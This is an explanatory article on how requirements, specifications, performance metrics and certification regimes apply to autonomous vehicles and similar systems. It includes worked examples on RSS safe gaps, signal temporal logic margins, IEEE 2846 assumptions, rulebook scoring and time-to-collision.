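# Performance metrics in the standards and certification of autonomous systems

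## What requirements, specifications, metrics and certification are

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without a person supervising or controlling it. Driverless taxis are the best-known kind, and some drones, care robots and software agents also qualify. Before such a system is used among people, somebody has to vouch for it, which requires measurement. Engineers state what the system must achieve or avoid, choose quantities that show how well it does so, called performance metrics, and decide what result is good enough. Metrics turn a vague demand such as "drive safely" into one that a tester can check and an authority can enforce.

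The definition of autonomy comes from Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, who add that the boundary is blurred. For example, a robot may plan its own path while a remote operator chooses its destination. Certification depends heavily on what the person still has to do. Under what they call partial autonomy, an operator must watch throughout and be ready to step in at once. Under high autonomy, the operator may leave the system alone only in certain circumstances, such as inside a fixed area.

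### The terms

A requirement states, in ordinary or legal language, what a system must achieve or avoid. For example, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) contains the requirement that an automated vehicle drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is easy to understand, but nobody can check it as written because it doesn't define the driver, the road or the weather. A specification is a requirement exact enough that any observed behaviour either satisfies it or does not.

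A metric is a defined quantity, with a unit and a way of measuring it. For the specification "The car stops with its front bumper behind the line", one metric is the distance from bumper to line in centimetres, which also shows how far past the line a car stopped. The acceptance criterion, or pass mark, is the value the metric must reach.

Some metrics are less objective than they look. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* that engineers can measure how often faults arise in a chip and trace whether a fault will reach the system's output. Engineers must still judge whether the consequence counts as a failure and how serious it is, which leaves them some room to argue for a milder classification. A failure rate is therefore only as objective as the definition of failure it uses. The same paper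 distinguishes reliability, which is how seldom a system fails, from safety, which is whether it fails harmlessly. For example, a car that pulled over at every odd shadow would be safe but unreliable.

Fisher and colleagues distinguish regulations, standards and certification, which people mix up in everyday speech. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets so that people design and operate systems safely. Standards are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Certification is when an independent body determines that a system complies. They describe it as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate establishes that a system meets the stated rules, and how safe that makes the system depends on those rules.

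### From requirement to monitoring

A driverless car must not hit a vehicle that cuts in. This requirement is clear but too strict, since another driver may swerve into the lane one metre ahead of the bumper, where no braking could help. A specification states the conditions under which the car must avoid a collision. An illustrative one might say that the two vehicles do not touch if the other vehicle crosses the lane marking at least 20 metres ahead, travelling at most 10 metres per second slower. At those limits the time to collision, meaning the seconds until impact if both vehicles kept their speed and course, is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds. A car that starts braking after half a second has 15 metres left in which to lose 10 metres per second. This requires a deceleration of 10² ÷ (2 × 15), or about 3.3 metres per second squared, which ordinary brakes can easily achieve on a dry road. The metric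 could be the smallest gap between the vehicles during the manoeuvre, and the pass mark a gap of at least one metre in every run. Engineers decide how many runs will count as enough evidence (the validation target), then repeat the manoeuvre on a track and in simulation. Somebody judges the results and approves the car. Once it is on the road, its recorders log real cut-ins, and the manufacturer checks whether the car handles them as well as expected from the tests.

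An error at any step in this chain makes the later steps unreliable. The specification's 20 metres, for example, may be too lenient. A vehicle that cuts in at 15 metres leaves 10 metres after the half-second delay, and the car could still avoid a crash by decelerating at 5 metres per second squared. But the car could hit every such vehicle and keep a perfect test record, because the specification doesn't cover cut-ins at 15 metres. The metric may also be at fault. The gap to the vehicle in front doesn't measure the risk that the driver behind will run into the car if it brakes harder than it needs to.

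Requirements can also fail, usually because they leave something out. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller that must keep the airspace free of conflicts. It can do so perfectly by grounding every aircraft. A driverless car that never leaves the garage poses the same problem. For the air traffic controller, Fisher and colleagues propose that the regulator state how busy the system has to be, for instance by setting a maximum wait for takeoff clearance.

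In 2015 it emerged that certain car manufacturers had fitted cars with illegal "defeat devices", software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions during it. In regular driving, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, emissions were far above the legal limits. The cars had been approved because they met those limits in the laboratory, even though they did not meet them on the road. As part of the EU's response, each member state must now check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and at least a fifth of the checks must concern emissions, including emissions in real driving. An autonomous car could show a similar mismatch between tests and road use without any fraud, if it handled the situations its developers had rehearsed better than other situations.

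### What autonomy changes

Most of this chain is older than autonomous systems. Tyres, brake hoses and lamps have had specifications and tests for decades. Those tests didn't cover driving itself, because a licensed human did it. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the entire driving task while it is active, including steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. The old rules were written for vehicles with human drivers, so the UN's vehicle forum had to amend roughly 90 of them in June 2026 to keep them applicable to vehicles with an ADS, including those without a driver's controls, according to UN News.

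Fisher and colleagues observe that system requirements assume a trained driver or pilot will behave "professionally" without spelling out what that involves. Examiners do not check that a pilot wants to stay alive, knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or will recognise a bad engine noise the first time they hear it. Software has none of these qualities unless someone specifies them. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from human licensing, listing both what examiners test and what they take for granted, and then working out how to assess each item in a machine. Some tests would need replacing, such as written exams, which work for people because their memory is limited and they have to reason. A program could store every answer without being able to apply any of them.

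They also divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, so that an assessor can treat each differently. The lowest layer consists of reactions, such as the rapid adjustments of an autopilot. The middle layer consists of rules, such as the rules of the air. The top layer consists of principles, which apply when something unforeseen happens and the system may have to break the rules, as when a car crosses to the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle. At this layer, an assessor may need to know why the system acted as well as what it did. For example, speeding is a fault if the car misread the limit, but may not be if the car judged that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash. However, German law as the paper describes it forbids speeding even to save a life.

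The human driver also dealt with hazards that engineers had not listed. According to Fisher and colleagues, existing approaches to certification often assume that the possible hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that the list will not change during the system's life. The first two assumptions fail on public roads. The usual response is to limit the conditions in which the system operates. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for, including the roads, speeds, weather and traffic. Jenihhin and colleagues present it as a way to divide an unmanageable variety of conditions into a countable number of cases. This helps a good deal, since a shuttle that runs only by day on ten streets needs no evidence about motorways at night. But the list of hazards remains incomplete even within a narrow ODD, because a lorry can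 shed its load on a dry motorway at noon.

The third assumption fails because software changes. A carmaker can alter how thousands of vehicles drive with one update, and a component that keeps learning in use may acquire behaviour that no tester saw. Participants at a March 2022 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that even a product with a "safe" certificate would need a way to ensure that later changes had not made it worse. *Workshop Report* (Schlenoff, Lightman and colleagues, 2022) also records the view that a vehicle's AI should be tested continuously, because sensors degrade and conditions change even when the code stays the same.

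### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission and, for vehicles, SAE International. A standard binds a manufacturer only where a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. Fisher and colleagues report that ISO alone has published nearly 900 standards for the automotive sector, and that regulators never use many of the standards in circulation. One influential standard, ISO 26262, deals with dangers from design errors and random hardware failures in a vehicle's electronics. It leaves out much of the problem, because a car whose electronics all work can still misjudge a junction.

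Governments set binding rules and apply them to vehicles in two different ways. In the first, type approval, an authority must approve a design before anyone may sell it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), for example, a national approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle satisfies the technical requirements. It may designate a technical service, in effect a testing laboratory or inspection body, to carry out the tests. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, declaring that the vehicle matches the approved type. The authority can also withdraw an approval.

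The United States relies on self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards but does not approve vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), the manufacturer must certify that its product meets every applicable standard and must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. The agency periodically tests products afterwards, and a violation can cost up to $27,168. A product that no standard covers needs no certification, as NHTSA told a seller of aftermarket seat covers, but it must still be free of safety defects. A US manufacturer's certificate does not count as certification under the definition that Fisher and colleagues use, which requires a determination by an independent body.

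The regime affects what form a metric must take. US law requires each federal standard to use objective terms, which makes sense where the company and the regulator test separately, perhaps years apart, and need to reach the same answer. NHTSA (2020) took the position that the test procedures in its standards apply to the agency's own compliance testing, and that a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that those procedures will work on it. An approval authority that deals with the manufacturer before sale has more room for judgement, because it can ask for more evidence and withhold approval until it is satisfied.

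International agreements connect the two regimes without merging them. Vehicles approved in one country under a 1958 UN agreement can be sold in the other member countries without further controls. A 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, provides for common rules but no mutual recognition, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* explains. In June 2026, the UN forum voted to add the same ADS rules to both agreements. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation takes effect under that agreement around the end of January 2027. The regulation relies more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

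### What two NIST workshops found missing

NIST develops measurements and has no power to regulate, so it was a natural host for a discussion of what the field could not yet measure. The accounts of its workshops summarise opinions without recording how many participants held them, so they are better evidence of where the gaps were than of how widely people agreed on them.

In 2022 panellists complained first that they had no standard vocabulary for describing a vehicle's surroundings or the level of safety to expect in them. Each sensor maker defined its own metrics, so carmakers had to sort out the differences supplier by supplier. Many participants asked for performance requirements, and those concerned with safety wanted a measure of it other than miles driven. Others doubted that anyone could design a credible test to quantify safety in a meaningful way. The group's fallback was a set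 of reference scenarios tied to particular uses. Participants accepted that companies might pick the uses that suited them, because they preferred an imperfect baseline to none. Adam Campbell of Gatik, which runs autonomous delivery vehicles, warned that the courts would set minimum expectations if industry did not.

The second workshop, in September 2023, drew more than 600 people, and much of the list was still unresolved. *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) reports that there were few standard procedures for testing the many factors that affect a sensor's performance. Open data sets were scarce because manufacturers treat their data as property, and small companies could not afford realistic test sites. The report calls for tests built around the ODD. Sensor tests matter because they can reveal problems like one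 NIST found in its own laboratory, where lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) lost a significant share of its data on certain targets when researchers put them together, for example a black one and a highly reflective one.

There was less agreement on the pass mark than on the measurements. One speaker proposed a target of 730 million miles driven per death, ten times the US figure for human drivers of about 73 million. Elsewhere the same document equates the strictest automotive risk class with a 75-fold improvement, which would be roughly 5.5 billion miles per death on that baseline. It gives Tesla's figure as three to ten times better and says the public expects essentially no failures. Participants in 2022 had already concluded that NIST might not be the right body to choose among such figures, and suggested that legislators, insurers and risk assessors might eventually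 do it.

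## Writing a requirement and making it precise enough to check

The speakers at the NIST workshops could not agree on a pass mark. A pass mark is useful only once someone has written down what the vehicle must do, in terms precise enough to check against a recording of a drive, but most requirements are far less precise than that when first written.

### From a hazard to a test

For example, the developers of an automated shuttle bus for a ring road would first state its use and ODD: carrying passengers by day, on a dry dual carriageway, at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). These limits determine which hazards they have to consider. The hazards include a lorry braking hard at the tail of a traffic jam, but not black ice.

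One systematic way to look for hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends. Analysts take each command the system can issue and ask how it could lead to harm. The system might fail to issue the command when it should, issue it when it shouldn't, or get the timing or duration wrong. With braking, the shuttle might fail to brake for the lorry, or brake for a shadow and be hit from behind by a car. It might also brake too late, or release the brakes while the lorry is still slowing down. The developers need at least one requirement for each of these failures.

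For late braking they might write, "The shuttle shall keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead." Two testers could watch the same drive and disagree about whether it did. "Safe" has no agreed value, and "distance" might start at the bumper or at a sensor on the roof. The developers therefore replace the vague words with quantities, and record how each line follows from the one before. An illustrative record for this hazard might look like this:

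| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use and ODD | Passenger shuttle; dry dual carriageway by day; up to 20 m/s |
| Hazard | The vehicle ahead brakes hard and the shuttle brakes too late |
| Requirement | The shuttle keeps enough distance to stop without hitting the vehicle ahead |
| Specification | When both vehicles travel at 20 m/s, the gap is at least 57 m, except in the 10 s after another vehicle cuts in |
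| Metric | Gap in metres from the shuttle's front bumper to the rear bumper of the nearest vehicle ahead in its lane, ten readings a second |
| Test | The lead vehicle brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², on a track and in simulation |

This record is called a trace. If the operator later wants to run the shuttle in the rain, the developers can use the trace to find every number that assumed a dry road. They can also use it to find hazards that no test covers, which are gaps in the evidence, and tests that address no hazard, which may waste track time.

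### What the US defence guidance asks for

Armed forces buy autonomous systems under contract, so they have a strong interest in requirements that suppliers can't dispute. *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* (Middleton, 2021) gives eight criteria for a good requirement. It should be specific, covering a single capability, and objectively verifiable. It should be clear enough that every reader understands it the same way, and accurate, with units and tolerances. It should also be feasible, necessary to some higher-level aim, consistent with the other requirements, and explicit about the conditions in which it applies.

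Middleton applies the criteria to an imaginary robot vehicle that travels with a crewed force and jams enemy electronics. A poor requirement would have it "maneuver to and maintain assigned formation position for 95% of maneuver operations". This doesn't specify where the position is, or whether a vehicle that drifts away for a minute has failed the whole operation. In the rewritten version, the robot must stay 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead of or behind it. It must start and stop within 10 seconds of that vehicle doing so, and match the vehicle's speed to within 5 metres per second and its direction to within 10 degrees. If the robot is out of position, it must start moving back within 10 seconds, at more than 10 metres per second, and report the reason.

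This is much better, but it breaks Middleton's own rule about consistency. If the force is moving at 3 metres per second and the robot has fallen out of position, the robot must return at more than 10 metres per second, yet matching the other vehicle's speed to within 5 limits it to 8. Adding that the robot has to match speed only once it is in position would fix this. A reader could easily miss the conflict in a page of sensible sentences, but software can find it easily now that the sentences contain numbers. Middleton mentions software that turns written requirements into logic for this purpose.

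The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a similar problem with a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who don't know much about autonomy may require both that the arm touch no objects and that it grasp the tool. If they try to fix the contradiction by listing the objects the arm must avoid, the requirement allows it to hit anything else. Or they may delete every detail as untestable, which leaves the designer with little idea of what the arm should do. The guidebook says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, or untestable, and these drafts have most of those faults.

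The guidebook's main advice is to state what the system should achieve and leave out how, unless the method matters. People tend to describe how a human does the job. For example, learner drivers are taught to check the mirror before changing lane, but a car with sensors on all sides doesn't need a mirror, so the requirement should be that it detects whether the next lane is clear. The guidebook also recommends that requirement writers record the operating conditions they have assumed, say which decisions the machine makes, and involve testers from the start.

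Middleton is just as critical of metrics. The percentage of mission time that the robot spends in formation is a poor metric, because being a metre out of position counts the same as being a kilometre out. Middleton would rather record the actual spacing throughout the mission, the spacing that the robot perceived, and any obstacle warnings, so that an analyst can see whether the robot was lost or was correctly driving round a ditch. Somebody must eventually compare a single figure with the pass mark, so the percentage is still useful, but an analyst can easily calculate it from the full record and couldn't reconstruct that record from the percentage alone.

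*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) pairs requirements with metrics for a driverless lorry. "No flat tires" becomes a pressure of 50 to 60 pounds per square inch in each tyre. "Stops at red lights" becomes stopping within n metres of the light or the line on the road, but a lorry could meet that metric by stopping just past the line. The paper leaves the metric for "follows local traffic laws" blank.

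### Signal temporal logic and the satisfaction margin

Requirements about driving usually involve time. A short following gap may be acceptable for half a second after another vehicle cuts in, but keeping the same gap for a minute is tailgating. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing requirements of this kind. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) credits it to a 2004 paper by Maler and Nickovic.

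An STL formula starts from comparisons such as "gap > 5 metres". Engineers combine these using "and", "or" and "not", and add operators for time. "Always" means that the comparison holds at every moment of a stated interval. "Eventually within t seconds" means that it holds at least once in that time. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024), which uses a simpler logic related to STL, has examples such as "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left".

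The formula gives a yes or no. It also gives a margin, which the literature calls robustness, that shows by how much a behaviour passes or fails. Suppose a car cuts in 14 metres ahead of the shuttle. One specification is that the gap always stays above 5 metres for the next 5 seconds. Another is that it eventually exceeds 20 metres within 4 seconds. The recorder takes these readings:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
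|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 14 | 11 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Gap minus 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| Gap minus 20 | −6 | −9 | −11 | −8 | −2 | 4 |

For "always", the margin is the smallest value in the interval, because a single violation breaks the rule. Here it is 4 metres, so the shuttle passes. For "eventually", the margin is the largest value, because the condition has to hold only once. Up to the fourth second the largest value is −2 metres, so the shuttle fails by 2 metres. If the specification had allowed 5 seconds, the shuttle would have passed by 4 metres. When engineers join the two specifications with "and", the margin is the smaller of the two, −2 metres.

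A tester learns much more from the margin than from the verdict. Ten passes by 4 metres are more reassuring than ten passes by 4 centimetres, and a margin that shrinks as the cut-in gets closer shows where to test next. However, the margin covers only the recorded moments, and the gap could have dropped below 9 metres between two readings.

Margins are hard to interpret when a formula mixes units, since 2 metres can't be compared with 2 metres per second. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), which uses a language model to draft the formulas, divides each quantity by a typical value to make them comparable. The paper also notes that a requirement that something "always" holds is true over an empty interval, because there is no moment at which it could be false. A perfect score may therefore mean that the situation never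 came up, so testers should count the runs in which each rule applied.

A violation can also be measured in different ways. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents 19 driving rules in checkable form, many of them in STL. For the rule that a car must stay on the drivable area, it measures both how much of the car is outside and how far away the car is, because the first number stops growing once the whole car is outside. For clearance, it compares the worst single violation with the sum of all violations. If one car passes a cyclist 60 centimetres too close at a single reading, and another is 10 centimetres too close at ten readings in a row, the first is worse by the maximum (60 against 10) and the second is worse by the sum (100 against 60).

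### The RSS minimum gap

STL can express a minimum gap but doesn't determine how large it should be. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model from the company Mobileye, is one well-known way to choose it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash, and they try to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. The model is based on five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

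The rule about hitting from behind leads to a minimum gap. In the worst case the lead car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The following car takes some time to respond, and may even be accelerating meanwhile. It then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. Let v be the follower's speed, u the lead car's speed, t the response time, a the follower's greatest acceleration during that time, b its minimum braking and B the lead car's maximum braking. The gap needed is

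d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are how far the follower travels while responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's braking distance. The formula assumes that B is greater than b.

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the follower takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The lead car brakes at 8. The follower covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres while responding and reaches 22 metres per second. It needs another 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, which is rounded up to 57 metres in the shuttle's specification.

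If the follower can guarantee braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 40.3 metres and the minimum gap to about 36 metres. With cars 4.5 metres long, a lane then carries about 1,760 cars an hour, compared with about 1,180 at the longer gap. But the shorter gap is safe only if the follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more every time, including with worn tyres and with passengers standing in the aisle.

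When the gap becomes too short, RSS also requires the car to accelerate by no more than a during the response time, and then to brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response restores it or stops the car before a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves similar results with formal verification tools, including a version for cars heading towards each other.

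The proof depends on the lead car braking no harder than B. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and in the worst case a follower at the minimum gap needs 5 more metres to avoid a collision. The follower cannot know how hard the lead car can brake. Assuming that the lead car could stop instantly would be impractical, because the follower would then need a gap of 81.5 metres in this example. The parameters therefore set the level of safety, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose them.

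### IEEE 2846 and assumptions about other people

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in 2022. For a set of driving situations, it lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about what other road users might reasonably do. According to the scope statement in IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A companion guide, IEEE (2024), describes how to choose and check values for the assumptions.

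Those values matter more than the list. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen with a speed limit of 50 km/h. For each situation, they identified which movements could bring another road user closer, then used the largest value in the data as the limit. When a car followed another vehicle, the relevant movement was the leader's braking, which reached a maximum of about 2 metres per second squared across 328 cases.

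This is a quarter of the figure in the RSS example. If the shuttle's developers adopted it and kept their other numbers, the gap they needed at 20 metres per second would shrink from 56.5 metres to 6. The RSS formula no longer applies, because the follower now brakes harder than the leader. Instead, the gap closes by 2 metres during the response time and 4 more before the speeds are equal. If a lorry makes an emergency stop with the shuttle 6 metres behind, the shuttle will hit it. Certad and colleagues quote a definition of reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Emergency stops easily meet that definition, but three hours on a quiet campus may not include one. Certad and colleagues warn that their limit for pedestrians walking ahead of a car may be unrepresentative, because it rests on three cases. The limit for vehicles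 rests on a larger sample but has a similar weakness.

IEEE (2026) reported in May that it had approved an amendment adding more situations and road users. The working group's eight voting members were all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators occasionally attended as observers. Companies have the data and expertise, but they benefit from shorter gaps and smoother rides. That is a good reason for regulators to set the numbers, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues believe they should.

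### Turning traffic law into formulas

Traffic law already contains many debated and approved requirements, so researchers have tried to formalise it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) divides the work into codification and concretisation. Codification puts a rule into logical form, with a premise that defines when the rule applies, including any exceptions, and a conclusion that specifies what must then be true. Concretisation gives the rule's terms exact meanings and requires most of the judgement.

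Under German law, a driver must generally keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) gives a formula for this distance that is almost the same as the RSS one, except that it assumes the follower keeps a constant speed while responding. With the numbers used above, the gap is 20 + 50 − 25 = 45 metres, compared with 56.5 metres for RSS. A shuttle 50 metres behind a lorry would therefore satisfy the *SanDRA* formula but not the RSS one. Both formulas are reasonable readings of the law, but the word "generally" in the law also allows exceptions that neither formula covers.

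Researchers have covered only parts of the law in this way. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes formal versions of German motorway rules and of provisions from the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found that only one of the earlier projects it reviewed had dealt with junctions. More recently, researchers have tried to speed up the translation, although somebody must still decide what "far enough" means. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving situations from the law.

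Rules can also conflict. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into software that gives a car the rules that apply at the moment. The Highway Code distinguishes what drivers "must" do, which is a legal duty, from what they "should" do. A conflict between a "must" and a "should" is straightforward to resolve, but when two "shoulds" conflict, the software leaves the decision to the car.

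### Ranking the rules

In this field, a rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposed the idea and suggested that an international rulebook could hold the rules that are valid everywhere, while regional rulebooks added local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. The ranking doesn't have to cover every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that one rule may outrank another, the two may be equal, or they may be incomparable, meaning the rulebook doesn't specify which matters more.

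Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. The swerve would be a lane-keeping failure on a checklist, but the right choice under a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions with people first.

They also score a drive against a rulebook. Each rule has a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it, and the score is the sum of the weights of the broken rules. For example, a rulebook might have "no collision" at the top, another rule beneath it, and two equal rules at the bottom, one of which is to keep clear of vehicles on the right. The weights are then 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that breaks the collision and right-clearance rules scores 9. Breaking all three lower rules scores only 6, so breaking lower-ranked rules can never outweigh a collision.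 However, the score ignores severity. A scraped bumper and a fatal crash both count as 8, and only the separate measure of each violation distinguishes them.

Chang and colleagues compared the order of rules in their rulebook with human judgements of pairs of drives in 92 situations. The rulebook ranked the drives the same way people did about 81% of the time, which is close to the practical limit, since the typical individual agreed with the group only about 84% of the time. But people's preferences show what looks like good driving to them, which is weaker evidence of safety than crash data. In one situation, where several pedestrians walked close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to keep clear of them above holding course. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

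Small changes of wording also affected the results. One rule required the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only its centre to be there, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 pairs. Changing how the software classified vehicles as in front altered only 23 preferences, but it changed the deciding rule in 251 cases. The deciding rule would matter after a crash, when investigators want to know why the car acted as it did.

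### When the specification is incomplete

A system can satisfy every line of its specification and still be unsafe. Suppose the shuttle's camera fails to detect a low, empty trailer. The software calculates a gap of 90 metres to the next vehicle it detects and records a comfortable margin until impact. The RSS proof still holds, because it covers only decisions based on correct information. IEEE 2846 doesn't help either, since it excludes perception errors.

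Tate and colleagues argue that showing a robot's route-planning software follows its design is not enough for a licence, because the design itself may produce bad routes.

One response is to write the missing requirements. This works well for the trailer, because the developers can set a requirement for detecting low objects and have testers measure distances with independent equipment instead of trusting the shuttle's own sensors. But it works only when somebody has noticed that a requirement is missing. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes complete knowledge of the situations a system will meet as "effectively impossible" when people write its requirements.

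Another way to cover situations that nobody foresaw is to keep a general duty on top of the detailed rules. The last of the five RSS rules, for example, is to avoid any crash that one can safely avoid. But a general duty brings back some of the vagueness that the specification was meant to remove. Lawyers already disagree about what "shall not cause a collision" would mean.

The guidebook also recommends assurance cases, another name for safety cases. The developers break a broad claim, such as "the shuttle is safe on the ring road", into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. They must also write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, such as "a lorry may brake harder than 8 metres per second squared". A reviewer can then ask how often lorries brake that hard. This is an improvement on a list of passed tests, but the case will still omit any defeater that nobody has thought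 of, and the guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, trace part of the problem to the usual practice of treating requirements as complete and fixed before a system goes into operation. They want checks to continue while the system runs, particularly if it adapts. The shuttle could log how hard the vehicles ahead of it brake and raise an alarm the first time one brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. The developers would then learn that their assumption about braking was false without waiting for a crash. However, a monitor like this has specifications of its own, and Tate and colleagues point out that somebody has to verify it by other means.

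Meeting a specification can't prove a system safe, but that is no reason to prefer vaguer requirements. "Keep a safe distance" has the same gaps as the detailed version, and they are harder to find. Developers can, however, limit the harm an undiscovered gap causes. Tate and colleagues suggest as a model the way some US states license teenagers, who at first may not drive late at night or with young passengers, and gain these freedoms as they build up a clean record. The shuttle could likewise start with a few routes in dry weather at low speed, and move on to faster roads and rain as its record allowed.

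## Choosing metrics that track safety

If the shuttle's operator may move it to faster roads once it has a clean record, someone has to decide which events the record includes. A well-designed vehicle may drive for years before it seriously injures anyone, so developers and regulators count more frequent events, such as hard braking and near-collisions, as well as harm. These counts are useful only if they rise and fall with the risk of harm, and the evidence that they do is incomplete.

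### Four families of metrics

| Family | Example | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crashes that cause serious injury | Crashes per million km | Rare, and available only after somebody is hurt |
| Surrogate | Hard braking | Events per 1,000 km | May not follow the risk of a crash |
| Rule compliance | Failures to give way | Violations per 1,000 junctions | Some violations prevent crashes |
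| Process | Identified hazards with a completed test | Per cent | Only indirectly related to how the vehicle drives |

In 2018 RAND, a US research organisation, published a framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles. RAND calls outcome metrics "lagging" and calls surrogates and rule compliance "leading" measures, because these give a warning before anyone is hurt. It gives little weight to process metrics. A developer can score well on a process metric such as the percentage of listed hazards tested by listing fewer hazards.

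Some evidence supports rule compliance as a safety metric. RAND reports that human drivers who commit more traffic violations go on to have more crashes, and that the link is strongest for failing to yield and disobeying signals. This link may not hold for software. A person who jumps red lights may be impatient everywhere, whereas a program might misread one type of signal and drive well otherwise. RAND would rather have the vehicle record its own violations than rely on police records, which include only what an officer notices and acts on. It would also leave out parking offences and offences that involve judgement, such as reckless driving. Even then, the metric penalises a car for correctly crossing an unbroken line to avoid a crash.

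### Time to collision and other surrogates

Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing:

TTC = gap ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed)

Time to collision was 2 seconds in the earlier example, where a vehicle cut in 20 metres ahead while travelling 10 metres per second slower. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits the metric to Hayward in 1972 and describes it as the most used of its kind.

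When the follower is no faster than the leader, the two would never meet at their present speeds, so the TTC is infinite. Suppose the shuttle is 5 metres behind a lorry and both are doing 20 metres per second. The TTC is infinite, although the RSS formula in the previous section required a gap of 56.5 metres at that speed. If the lorry now brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the shuttle takes 1 second to respond, the gap shrinks by 4 metres before the shuttle starts to brake. The shuttle then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but hits the lorry about a tenth of a second later at a relative speed of roughly 30 km/h. An alarm set to a TTC of 1.5 seconds would have sounded about three-quarters of a second before the impact, too late to help. Anyone checking the recordings for dangerous driving would have seen an infinite TTC until the lorry braked, even if the shuttle had been tailgating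 for an hour.

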